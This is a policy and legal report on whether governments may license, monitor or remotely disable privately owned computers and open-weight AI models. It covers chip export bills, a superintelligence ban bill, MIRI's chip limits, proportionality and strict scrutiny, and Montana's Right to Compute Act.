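# Civil Liberties Objections to Governing What Individuals Compute

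## Computing power, model weights and the ways a government could control them

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the hardware it runs on. Compute means processing power, measured in chips or in the number of calculations a machine performs. A government that decides who gets chips, or what the chips may do, has some control over who can build and use AI systems. Most existing rules concern companies that own or rent data centres. Some proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe would go further by licensing, monitoring or remotely switching off computers that individuals own. Critics object that such measures violate rights to property, free expression and privacy.

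Suppose a bookkeeper owns a desktop computer whose graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory. She wants help with her clients' tax records but does not want to send them to an AI company, so she downloads Muse Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026, and unplugs the network cable. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for the compressed version, lists a 16.8-gigabyte file that fits her card and needs no network access after the download. From then on no company sees her questions, and nobody can take the model back. The dispute is over whether a government may require her to ask permission first, inspect what she computes, or turn the machine off. Someone who wanted the same model for fraud, or for something much worse, would take the same steps, and the two computers would look alike from outside.

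### What is in the file

The file consists of about 30 billion numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. A developer produces them by training, in which a program repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error until its predictions are good. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares the weights to dials that shape what the model produces. When training ends, the developer can save the weights, and anyone with the saved file and a suitable computer can run the model. Running the model to get answers is called inference, and the weights stay fixed during this stage.

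A company such as OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models private and lets customers send in questions, while a developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out that publication does not always include the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model. Muse Glimmer, however, has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0. Running an open-weight model on hardware one controls is called self-hosting. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026), an engineering paper on self-hosting larger models, gives the usual motives, which are that an outside service may expose sensitive data and that its owner can change the price, quota or terms at any time. It also names memory as a key barrier, because the computer has to hold the weights while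 it runs the model.

That is why compression matters to the bookkeeper. At the precision developers normally publish, each weight takes two bytes, so 30 billion weights take up 60 gigabytes. Meta rounded most of them to about four bits, or half a byte, which reduces the total to around 15 gigabytes plus some overhead. Meta reports an average drop of 1.0 per cent across 15 benchmarks for the version that fits her card.

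Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. It takes far less hardware than the original training but somewhat more than the bookkeeper has. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), by engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' model files online, puts the practical minimum at one Nvidia H100 (a data-centre AI chip) for the lightest method and eight for retraining all the weights. She could rent these chips. Fine-tuning matters to regulators because it can remove the safeguards that the developer built into an open-weight model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes.

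### Why a rule about training misses her

Most governments that wanted to single out the most powerful models did so by the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while a United States executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training above 10^26. Shivam reports that China's draft export controls of 2026 also use 10^26 as one of their criteria.

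An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed, a figure that NVIDIA gives for the kind of multiplication AI uses most. One such chip, working alone, would need this long to reach the higher threshold:

10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP per second = 10^11 seconds, or about 3,170 years.

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) notes that training often achieves 30 to 50 per cent of a chip's top speed. At that rate, one chip would need between 6,300 and 10,600 years to finish the training run. A company with 100,000 chips running at the same efficiency could finish it in three to six weeks, in a building that draws enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

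Inference, or running a trained model, takes far less computation than training it. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is two FLOP per active parameter for each token, which is about three quarters of a word. A model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active, therefore needs 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, and a reply of 500 tokens, close to 400 words, takes 3 × 10^13 FLOP. An H100 would finish that reply in about three hundredths of a second at full speed, or about a third of a second at the 10 per cent efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for inference. Meta measured 74.9 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, a card for home computers, and at that speed the reply would take just under seven seconds.

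Counting inference towards the same total would not close the gap. Running day and night, that home card would perform roughly 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP a year, so its owner would need about 700,000 years to reach 10^26. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because one low enough to include her would include nearly everyone with a good graphics card.

Drafters of these controls deliberately left out people who only run a copy of a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which set out the case for governing AI through hardware, argues that regulators should look at training precisely because they cannot reliably find the copies afterwards. A single copy runs on little compute, and people can share the file online or steal it from its developer. Training, by contrast, happens in a few places that are hard to hide. Regulators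 would therefore check a model before it spreads and leave alone the people who run copies. The paper recommends excluding small-scale computing from the controls altogether.

The reasoning depends on training compute being a fair guide to what a model can do, and it is becoming a less reliable one. Ansari describes developers who get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each question or connecting it to tools, and others who fit abilities that once required a data centre into models small enough for a home computer. In his illustration, a capability that would ordinarily take 10^26 FLOP of training takes only 10^24 when the model does more work at the time of use. Muse Glimmer was made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, here Meta's Muse Spark. People who fear what such small models will be able to do have a reason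 to want rules on inference, some of which happens in people's homes. The tools for governing inference barely exist. *Beyond Training* classifies twenty inference-time mechanisms, but its ratings rest on evidence from commercial providers, and it treats models that people run on their own machines as a gap in coverage.

### Four kinds of control

Sastry and colleagues prefer intervening in hardware to intervening in data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold, and because few firms make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones. Weights have none of these properties, since copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. The four kinds of control below differ mainly in how much they rely on chips and how much on weights.

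**Licensing and registration.** A licence makes an activity conditional on permission, while a register only requires that it be recorded. Sastry and colleagues sketch an international register in which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced AI chip, so that auditors could trace chips that went astray. Every chip would need a tamper-resistant identifier, and they leave open how to add one cheaply. They also ask how far small-scale consumers could stay out of the register, a question they want considered before it is built. If a legislature extended the register to home graphics cards, it would record the individuals who buy them.

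**Monitoring.** Companies that rent out computing over the internet already count the hours each customer uses, because they bill for them. A government could require them to check who their customers are and report the largest jobs. Finding out what a chip is computing is harder, since the chip receives only a stream of very basic instructions. In a data centre, network traffic offers some clues, because machines that serve users constantly exchange data with the internet, while machines in training mostly read data stored nearby. The bookkeeper's computer has no such traffic, so monitoring it would require putting a reporting mechanism inside the machine or entering the room. Ansari finds that fifteen of his twenty mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis, but he adds that this readiness depends on a cooperative operator, and the operator of a self-hosted model is the person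 being monitored. Sastry and colleagues favour research into monitoring that protects privacy, but call naive versions potentially disastrous for privacy and human rights.

**Remote disabling.** Sastry and colleagues describe a chip with a small co-processor that holds a cryptographically signed certificate, which works as a licence to operate. The regulator renews the certificate at intervals and the manufacturer administers it. If it expires or proves false, the chip stops or slows down. Sastry and colleagues stress that the idea is speculative, that an attacker might take control of the mechanism, and that only an extremely high expected harm could justify it. A certificate that needs periodic renewal lapses on a machine that never connects to the internet, whatever its owner has been doing, so the bookkeeper who stays offline to protect her clients would lose the use of her computer.

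**Limits on software or weights.** A government can forbid developers from publishing a model or require approval first, and the Chinese draft would do something like this for transfers abroad. It can also order a host to take a model down, or forbid people from possessing or running it. How much these measures achieve depends on timing. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and *Beyond the Binary* makes the same point about recalling them. The US government similarly tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Although Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, it has joined Nvidia in opposing a general ban on open weights, SiliconANGLE reports. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution,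 Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that restrictions now endanger innovation and liberty more than open models endanger security.

A government can apply these controls at several points between the chip factory and the bookkeeper's desk, and where it applies them largely determines what the bookkeeper notices.

| Point of control | What a rule could require there | Effect on the offline bookkeeper |
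|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Identifiers, expiring certificates, limits on linking chips together | Nothing for a card she already owns; a new card with a certificate could stop working |
| Seller | Identity checks, reports of sales, refusal of some buyers | A record that she owns the card, with no information about its use |
| Cloud provider | Customer checks, reports of large jobs, closing accounts | None, unless she rents chips for fine-tuning |
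| Model host | Approval before listing, removal of files, download records | She cannot fetch the next model; the one on her disk still runs |
| Owner | A licence, an inspection, a ban on possession | Direct, but an official has to look at her computer to enforce it |

The first four points involve companies, which keep accounts, have lawyers and are few enough for a regulator to deal with. Those companies know only what she bought and downloaded. The limit on linking chips is a special case, because it would hamper large training clusters but barely affect a person with one card. A rule governing what she does with a model she already holds must operate on her own machine, and most of the civil liberties objections concern rules of this kind.

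Three liberties are at stake there. Property is her claim to use and keep control of a thing she has paid for, which is weakened when someone else controls a switch on it. Expression covers her freedom to write, publish and receive information. It may also cover the model file, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and wants any licensing regime to include free-speech protections either way. Privacy is her interest in working unobserved at her own desk, and it covers her clients too.

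Anyone judging a particular rule should first establish what it requires and of whom, because a "chip register" may mean a list of data-centre hardware or a list of households. The next questions are what legal standard the rule has to meet, how much liberty it takes away, how large the danger is, and whether the rule would reduce that danger better than something milder. Weighing the liberty against the danger should come last, because to a reader who starts with the catastrophe, almost any restriction will seem minor by comparison, even one that would not prevent it.

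## What current laws and proposals would require of a private owner

Summaries of a rule usually leave out five details that its text specifies: whom it covers; what triggers it, such as a sale, an export, a number of chips or a model's capabilities; what the owner must do or let others do; whether anyone can switch something off; and the penalty for disobeying. These details tend to be in the definitions at the back, or to depend on whether the text uses "shall", which obliges an official to act, or "may", which leaves the decision to the official.

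The Chip Security Act covers only chips for data centres, and the Commerce Department could accept a regular stocktake in place of a tag. Summaries can miss these limits, even when they come from a supporter. In early December 2026, Maggie Eastland, writing in Business Standard, quoted Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, on a group of pending bills that includes it. Warren wanted a tag on every exported chip, to show which country had received it. Someone who heard only that description might worry about taking a gaming computer abroad, which the bill does not cover.

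### Rules on chips that leave the country

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act is meant to expose these smugglers. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025), members introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and a committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga, a sponsor, then offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The provisions described here come from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, and the final wording may differ.

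Under the amendment, the Secretary of Commerce has a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product exported to or moved within a foreign country. The definition of a covered product starts from existing export codes, which alone would catch some home hardware. In 2023 they stopped Nvidia from freely selling its RTX 4090 gaming card in China. But a covered product must also be designed or marketed by its maker for data centres, which excludes such cards. The Secretary must keep revising the definition so that it stays within that limit.

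A mechanism can take any of four forms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips should be;
- periodic statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them;
- location checks by "ping", a timed signal between the chip and a trusted server;
- anything else that gives the Secretary significant confidence that the chips have not gone to a barred country.

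A ping can limit how far away a chip could be because no signal travels faster than light. If a server in a known place gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since a busy network also causes delay. The check gives only a rough location and doesn't show what the chip is computing. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It describes the cost as feasible but not trivial, and warns that the method has serious shortcomings as a way of catching smugglers.

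The list of options was added late. The Senate version of May 2025, as published by U.S. Congress, defined a mechanism only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. Readers of that version had reason to fear something more intrusive than a stocktake. The newer list removes part of that worry, but its last item is still open-ended, and the Secretary chooses among the four options.

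The main burden on the owner or seller of an exported chip is accounting for it. The Secretary may keep a record of where each exported product is and who uses it, and may demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. The Secretary may also require a report whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when someone has tampered with it. These reports were compulsory in the committee's March version of the bill, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger without legal training who wants a stricter bill, also objects that the record is optional.

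The amendment's closing clauses matter most to a private owner. Nothing in the amendment may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a set area, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The same applies to extending the requirements to chips inside the United States. This means only that Congress is not ordering these things, and a neighbouring clause preserves the Secretary's existing enforcement powers under other laws. Two years after enactment, the Secretary must also study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and may later require them on exported chips. A critic could fairly ask Congress to prohibit kill switches outright, but these provisions give the Secretary no power over a card in an American home.

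Breaking the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful offence. The bill is close to becoming law. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate's defence bill already contained it, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland then reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to put it in the final package with minimal changes. Both chambers still had to pass that package, as they have every year for half a century. Nvidia, which had doubted that tracking was feasible, announced the same week that it would require certain foreign customers to run software that can locate its chips. The points to check in the final text are whether the bill still covers only data-centre hardware, still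 applies only to exports, and still does not order a kill switch.

A Chinese company can get around the export rules without smuggling by renting chips in a third country. The Commerce Department addressed this on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

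TPP is, roughly, the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

By Nvidia's published figures, an RTX 5090, one of the fastest home cards, has about two fifths of an H100's TPP, so it would take around 1,800 of them to reach the threshold. The duties fall on businesses in any case. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must find out who owns or controls their customers, and an operator that already serves a listed company has 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions. It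 includes no power to switch chips off and requires nothing of a person who keeps her one card at home.

### Rules on what a model can do

The Sanders-Casar bill would regulate AI systems by what they can do, so owning only a few chips would not exempt a person. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet available, so people were reacting to descriptions of the bill.

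The sponsors described the systems their bill would cover in three different ways. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' announcement when they introduced the bill on 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

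The difference could determine whether the ban covers an open-weight model, which anyone can modify. Some existing assistants arguably already match people on a broad range of tasks, but a ban on systems that exceed people across most domains would cover far fewer of them. Someone who formed a view of the bill from the early summary may therefore be worrying about a definition that the sponsors have since changed.

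Some critics claim that the bill would cover home computers, and they are partly right. The summary applies the ban to any "person or entity". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, which describes the bill as introduced, adds that it would prohibit acquiring and distributing banned systems as well as developing them. Company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly broke the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Offenders could also forfeit assets connected with the violation. The department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. A person who knowingly kept a banned model on a home computer would probably not be exempt.

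The sponsors' summary mentions no limit on chips, register of graphics cards or device inside the computer, and neither does Tom's Guide. An official could order the owner to stop running a system, which is different from being able to stop her card remotely. The bookkeeper's model is nowhere near outperforming people across most domains. The word "recklessly" would also partly protect a user who did not realise what she had downloaded.

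The bill is harder to interpret for systems short of superintelligence. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Tom's Guide says that the bill uses technical requirements to identify them. The bill also restricts systems with certain dangerous capabilities, and Casar gave the ability to develop biochemical weapons as an example. A small model might one day have that ability without being superintelligent. Neither the summary nor the press accounts reproduce the definitions that would determine whether running a downloaded copy at home counts as "deploying" it, or how the bill would treat a copy downloaded before the ban.

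The bill was still in committee months later. The Los Angeles Times judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but that was before the Democrats won the November elections. The bill will still lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it, perhaps with different definitions.

### Rules on how many chips a person owns

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose regulating ownership directly. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, and they want an international authority to monitor the hardware capable of producing it. They concede that nobody knows how many chips would be dangerous, so they suggest a low limit. It would be illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024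 without the authority's monitoring, even in a garage.

A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would require anyone holding more than roughly 16 H100-equivalents to keep them in declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. An H100-equivalent is hardware with the computing power of one H100, so slower chips count for less. The treaty would also prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at 30 to 50 per cent of their top speed would take between four and seven years to reach that limit, which helps to explain why the drafters could exempt smaller holdings from monitoring.

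Eight H100s fit in a single server, and the engineers at Hugging Face gave eight as the practical minimum for retraining all of Muse Glimmer's weights. A small company that did this on one such server would be exactly at the book's limit of eight. A university laboratory with three of these servers would be over both that limit and the limit of sixteen. If an RTX 5090 counts as two fifths of an H100, an individual would need about 20 of them to reach the lower limit and 40 to reach the higher one. Some people filled garages with that many cards to mine cryptocurrency, but a person who buys one card to play games or run a model is far below either limit.

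A private owner could come closer to the limit as home cards get faster, although a single card would need to be about 20 times as fast as today's to reach the lower limit by itself. The limit could also be reduced. It rests on not knowing where the danger begins, so it has no obvious minimum. If developers find ways to train dangerous models with less computation, the people who chose eight would have the same reason to choose four. No legislature has taken up either proposal, and the treaty would bind governments, which would then have to write the laws and penalties for owners.

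| Rule and status | What sets it off | What the owner or seller must do or allow | Switching off and penalties | Owner of a single home graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text; awaiting the final defence bill | Exporting a data-centre AI chip or moving it abroad | Show by audit, statement or timed signal that it has not gone to a barred country | No order for a kill switch; up to 20 years in prison for wilful offences | No duty |
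| Commerce Department rule, 16 November 2026; takes effect on official publication | Supplying a data centre that gives listed foreign companies access to more than about 750 H100s | Get a licence; check who owns the customers | No switch; restrictions on future supplies | No duty |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026; in committee | Superintelligence, dangerous capabilities, or a model that counts as advanced | Do not build, acquire or share a banned system; get approval before deploying an advanced one | The department could order a system made inoperative; up to 20 years in prison | No duty for the card; a banned model on it could be an offence |
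| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025; a proposal in a book | Owning more than eight top chips of 2024 | Accept international monitoring | Left to governments | No duty |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025; no government has adopted it | Holding more than about 16 H100-equivalents | Keep them in a declared, monitored facility | Left to governments | No duty |

### Four test controls

The laws and proposals change from month to month and combine several powers. This report uses four simpler rules, labelled A to D, to ask the same legal and moral questions about each kind of power separately.

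**Control A** is location verification on exported data-centre chips. The exporter or foreign owner must be able to show where a chip is, but the government does not learn what the chip computes and cannot turn it off. This is close to the Chip Security Act without its provisions for stronger mechanisms later. It burdens companies that trade in or operate expensive hardware abroad.

**Control B** requires people and companies to declare holdings above a limit of 8 to 16 H100-equivalents and to accept monitoring of how they use them. It follows the two MIRI proposals but is milder than the draft treaty, because owners could keep the hardware where it is. An owner of nine H100s would have to report them to an authority and let it check that she was not training a prohibited model, perhaps through a device on the machine or a visit. An American state that imposed B might also conflict with a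 right-to-compute law like Montana's, which requires strong justification for limits on owning and using computers.

**Control C** requires a licence to share or hold the weights of models that officials judge dangerous, however many cards the holder owns. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest, since it would ban acquiring and distributing the most dangerous systems and require approval for others. China's draft export controls are narrower because they cover sending models abroad, not keeping them at home. Under C, the bookkeeper could break the law with a computer she bought legally and has never connected to anything else, if officials had judged her model dangerous.

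**Control D** would put monitoring or a remote kill switch in every consumer graphics card. It would apply to every buyer, including the bookkeeper and people who play games, whatever they used the card for. A manufacturer or an official could see what the card was doing or stop it from working, and the owner would have no say after buying it.

No government is known to have proposed D. Sastry and colleagues sketched the closest design, an expiring certificate, but did not intend it for home computers. The Sanders-Casar bill would allow a system to be made inoperative, but through an order to a person rather than a switch in the card.

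D is still worth examining, because much of the opposition to A and B comes from people who expect them to be expanded into D. That prediction about later laws needs its own evidence. To get from the June text of the Chip Security Act to D, Congress would have to extend the act from exports to domestic sales and from data-centre chips to consumer cards, and then add a power to watch or disable the hardware.

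## The standards a restriction must meet: proportionality, strict scrutiny and right-to-compute laws

If a legislature enacted control D, which would put monitoring or a remote kill switch in every consumer graphics card, owners would challenge it in court, and the outcome would depend heavily on where they sued. A Canadian or German judge would expect the government to justify the restriction. An American judge would first decide what kind of right the rule affected. If the judge saw only a rule about equipment, the owners would probably lose unless they could show the rule had no conceivable justification. Right-to-compute laws, which began in Montana in 2025, are meant to make American governments meet a harder test when they restrict computers.

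### The four stages of proportionality

Canada's Supreme Court set out a widely copied version of the proportionality test in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had caught David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil. Under the drug law of the time, once a court had found that he possessed the drug, he had to prove that he did not mean to traffic in it. That infringed the presumption of innocence. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows a limit on a right only if the government can justify it "in a free and democratic society", and Chief Justice Brian Dickson broke that phrase down into four requirements:

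- legitimate aim: the purpose must be important enough to justify limiting a right;
- suitability: the restriction must have a rational connection to that purpose;
- necessity: it must limit the right as little as possible while still achieving the purpose;
- balancing: the good it does must be worth the harm to the right.

The court accepted that fighting drug trafficking was important enough. The law failed on suitability, because a person with a small amount of a drug may well intend to use it himself. A rule presuming that anyone with nine H100s was training a prohibited model would have the same weakness. Control B would require owners of more than 8 to 16 H100-equivalents to declare them and accept monitoring. It mostly avoids this weakness, because an authority would check what the owner was doing instead of presuming a violation.

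Canadian governments that lose under this test usually lose on necessity. A 1980 German case illustrates this step. Germany had banned the sale of puffed-rice Easter sweets that shoppers might mistake for solid chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the government could protect shoppers from deception and that a ban would do so. But a clear label would also have protected them while letting shops keep selling the sweets, so the court struck down the ban.

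A rule can pass every other stage and still fail at balancing. Even if a switch in every graphics card were the least restrictive way to prevent some danger, a court could hold that the danger was too small or too unlikely to justify the switch.

Article 52 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has similar requirements. A limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, be necessary, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. It must also respect the "essence" of the right, a core that no aim can override. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications would violate the essence of the right to private life. If the court took the same view of access to what people compute at home, the monitoring version of D could fail before the court weighed its benefits.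 The Charter binds national governments only when they are implementing EU law.

The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with 46 member countries, permits limits on private life and free expression that are "necessary in a democratic society". In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that "necessary" means more than useful but less than indispensable, and required a "pressing social need". The court also leaves national authorities some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, which tends to be wide on national security. Property gets weaker protection. A country may control how people use their property as it "deems necessary" in the general interest, provided it strikes a fair balance between the public and the owner. A European who objected to registering her graphics card would therefore do better to rely on her right to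 privacy than on her property rights.

Under all of these versions, the challenger first shows that the rule interferes with a right, and the government then has to justify the interference. This is a serious difficulty when the government is trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. *Oakes* required the government to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary standard in civil trials. Canadian courts later accepted a "reasoned apprehension of harm" where science could not settle a question, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld an obscenity law in 1992.

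Courts have been stricter about whether a milder measure would have worked. In 1995 the Canadian government lost a case over its ban on tobacco advertising, partly because it had no evidence that a partial ban would work less well and had withheld documents about the options it considered. A government that wanted to monitor home computers could probably rely on a reasoned fear of the danger, but it would also need evidence that a milder measure, such as reports from cloud providers, would not be enough.

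### Why the American tier often decides the case

American courts reviewing a law under the Constitution usually apply one of three levels, or tiers, of scrutiny. The level depends mainly on the right at stake and the kind of restriction, and it determines who has to persuade the court.

| Standard | How important the aim must be | How well the rule must fit the aim | Who must persuade the court |
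|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Any legitimate aim, even one that the legislature never mentioned | A reasonable connection | The challenger |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Important | A substantial connection, though a milder rule may exist | The government |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelling | Narrow tailoring, usually the least restrictive means | The government |
| Proportionality, for comparison | Important enough to limit a right | The mildest effective means, with benefits that outweigh the harm | The government |

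Rational basis review is very lenient. In 1923 Congress banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat, partly because buyers could mistake it for ordinary milk. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *United States v Carolene Products* (1938), holding that it was for Congress to decide whether honest labels would have protected buyers well enough. The German court faced much the same problem with its Easter sweets, but it decided that question itself and struck down the ban.

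A recent dispute over a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages shows how much a ruling can depend on the tier of scrutiny. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, and an appeals court applied rational basis review and allowed it. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

About 30 per cent of the laws that federal courts subjected to strict scrutiny from 1990 to 2003 survived, according to the law professor Adam Winkler, despite the standard's reputation for striking laws down. It is still hard to satisfy with uncertain evidence. When California restricted the sale of violent video games to children, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous studies of the games' effects were not enough. Canada's "reasoned apprehension" standard is easier for a government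 with uncertain evidence to meet.

The Supreme Court has never recognised a fundamental right to own a computer, and since the late 1930s it has applied the rational-basis test to most regulation of business and property. A federal version of control B would probably face only that test if its opponents based their challenge on ownership alone. Keeping the hardware at home would not help them much, because the Court held in *Gonzales v Raich* (2005) that Congress could prohibit cannabis that patients grew for their own medical use.

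Owners would have a better chance if they could show that the rule also affected another constitutional right. Inspecting a machine in someone's house may be a search, which is subject to a separate test under the Fourth Amendment. Control C, a licence to share or hold dangerous model weights, could face intermediate or strict scrutiny if a court treated the weights as speech. Owners would have the fewest such arguments against Control A, location checks on exported data-centre chips, because it neither inspects what a chip computes nor restricts what anyone publishes.

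### What Montana enacted

Montana raised the standard by statute when Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025. Under the act, government limits on people's freedom "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A clause between these two phrases refers to infringing "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and its grammar leaves some doubt over whether every restriction counts as an infringement or a challenger has to prove one. The findings at the start of the act support the broader reading, since they apply the same test to "any restrictions".

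*Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, identifies this standard as strict scrutiny, with the burden of proof on the government. The act never mentions the burden, but the word "demonstrably" also suggests that the government bears it.

The act counts an interest as compelling only if it is "of the highest order" for the public's protection and the government could not achieve it with a milder measure. It gives four examples: ensuring that AI-run critical infrastructure has a risk management policy, dealing with deception and fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. None concerns weapons or an AI system that escapes control, but the list is open-ended, and the preamble acknowledges concern that some uses of powerful computing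 may endanger public health and safety. A court would surely accept preventing mass deaths as an interest of the highest order. The harder question would be whether a register or a ban was the least restrictive way to prevent them.

The broad definition of computational resources includes any tool, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that helps to process, store or transmit information. Read literally, it covers graphics cards, downloaded models and data centres, as well as non-digital tools such as filing cabinets.

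The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, quotes the Montana test as ending with a compelling interest "in public health or safety". Those words are not in the enacted text or the current code (Montana Code Annotated, *Right to compute*, 2025). They would have narrowed the government's options, because a state could have struggled to justify a measure against fraud on grounds of health or safety.

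The Mackinac Center also mistakenly credits the act with a shutdown mechanism for AI systems and an annual review of risks, both of which were in an early version of the bill, still available from the Montana Legislature. That version would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or water system, to be able to disable the AI and return control to people within a reasonable time. The marked-up text in Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) shows that the sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" with "a risk management policy". The mistake is easy to make, since the bill tracker in Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025) still lists the bill as "requiring shutdowns".

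The remaining duty is light. The operator must write a reasonable policy after putting the system into use, taking account of a recognised standard such as the federal government's AI risk framework. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough. The duty applies only where the AI makes consequential decisions or is a substantial factor in them, and the act does not require anyone to install an off switch.

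### Who has to obey it

Suppose the bookkeeper lived in Montana and her city ordered residents to register their graphics cards. If she challenged the order, the city would have to show that it needed the register and that no milder measure would work. Without the act, she would probably have had the burden of proof. However, the act has no section on remedies, so she would need another legal basis for bringing the case. *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, written in support of a similar bill, claims that such a law forces the government to justify new burdens "before they can take effect", but the Montana act does not require advance approval.

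She would be worse off if the state legislature itself adopted control C. The act's definition of government action includes laws, but an ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature, and a later, more specific law would normally prevail. The act also protects only "lawful purposes", and running a particular model would not be lawful once the legislature had made it a crime to hold that model.

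In its findings, the legislature claims that the property and free expression rights in Montana's constitution already include a right to compute. Such a right would bind the legislature, but the courts decide what the constitution means. The bookkeeper might have a stronger claim under the constitution's separate privacy clause, which forbids infringements unless the state shows a compelling interest. Legislators cannot change that clause without a vote of the people.

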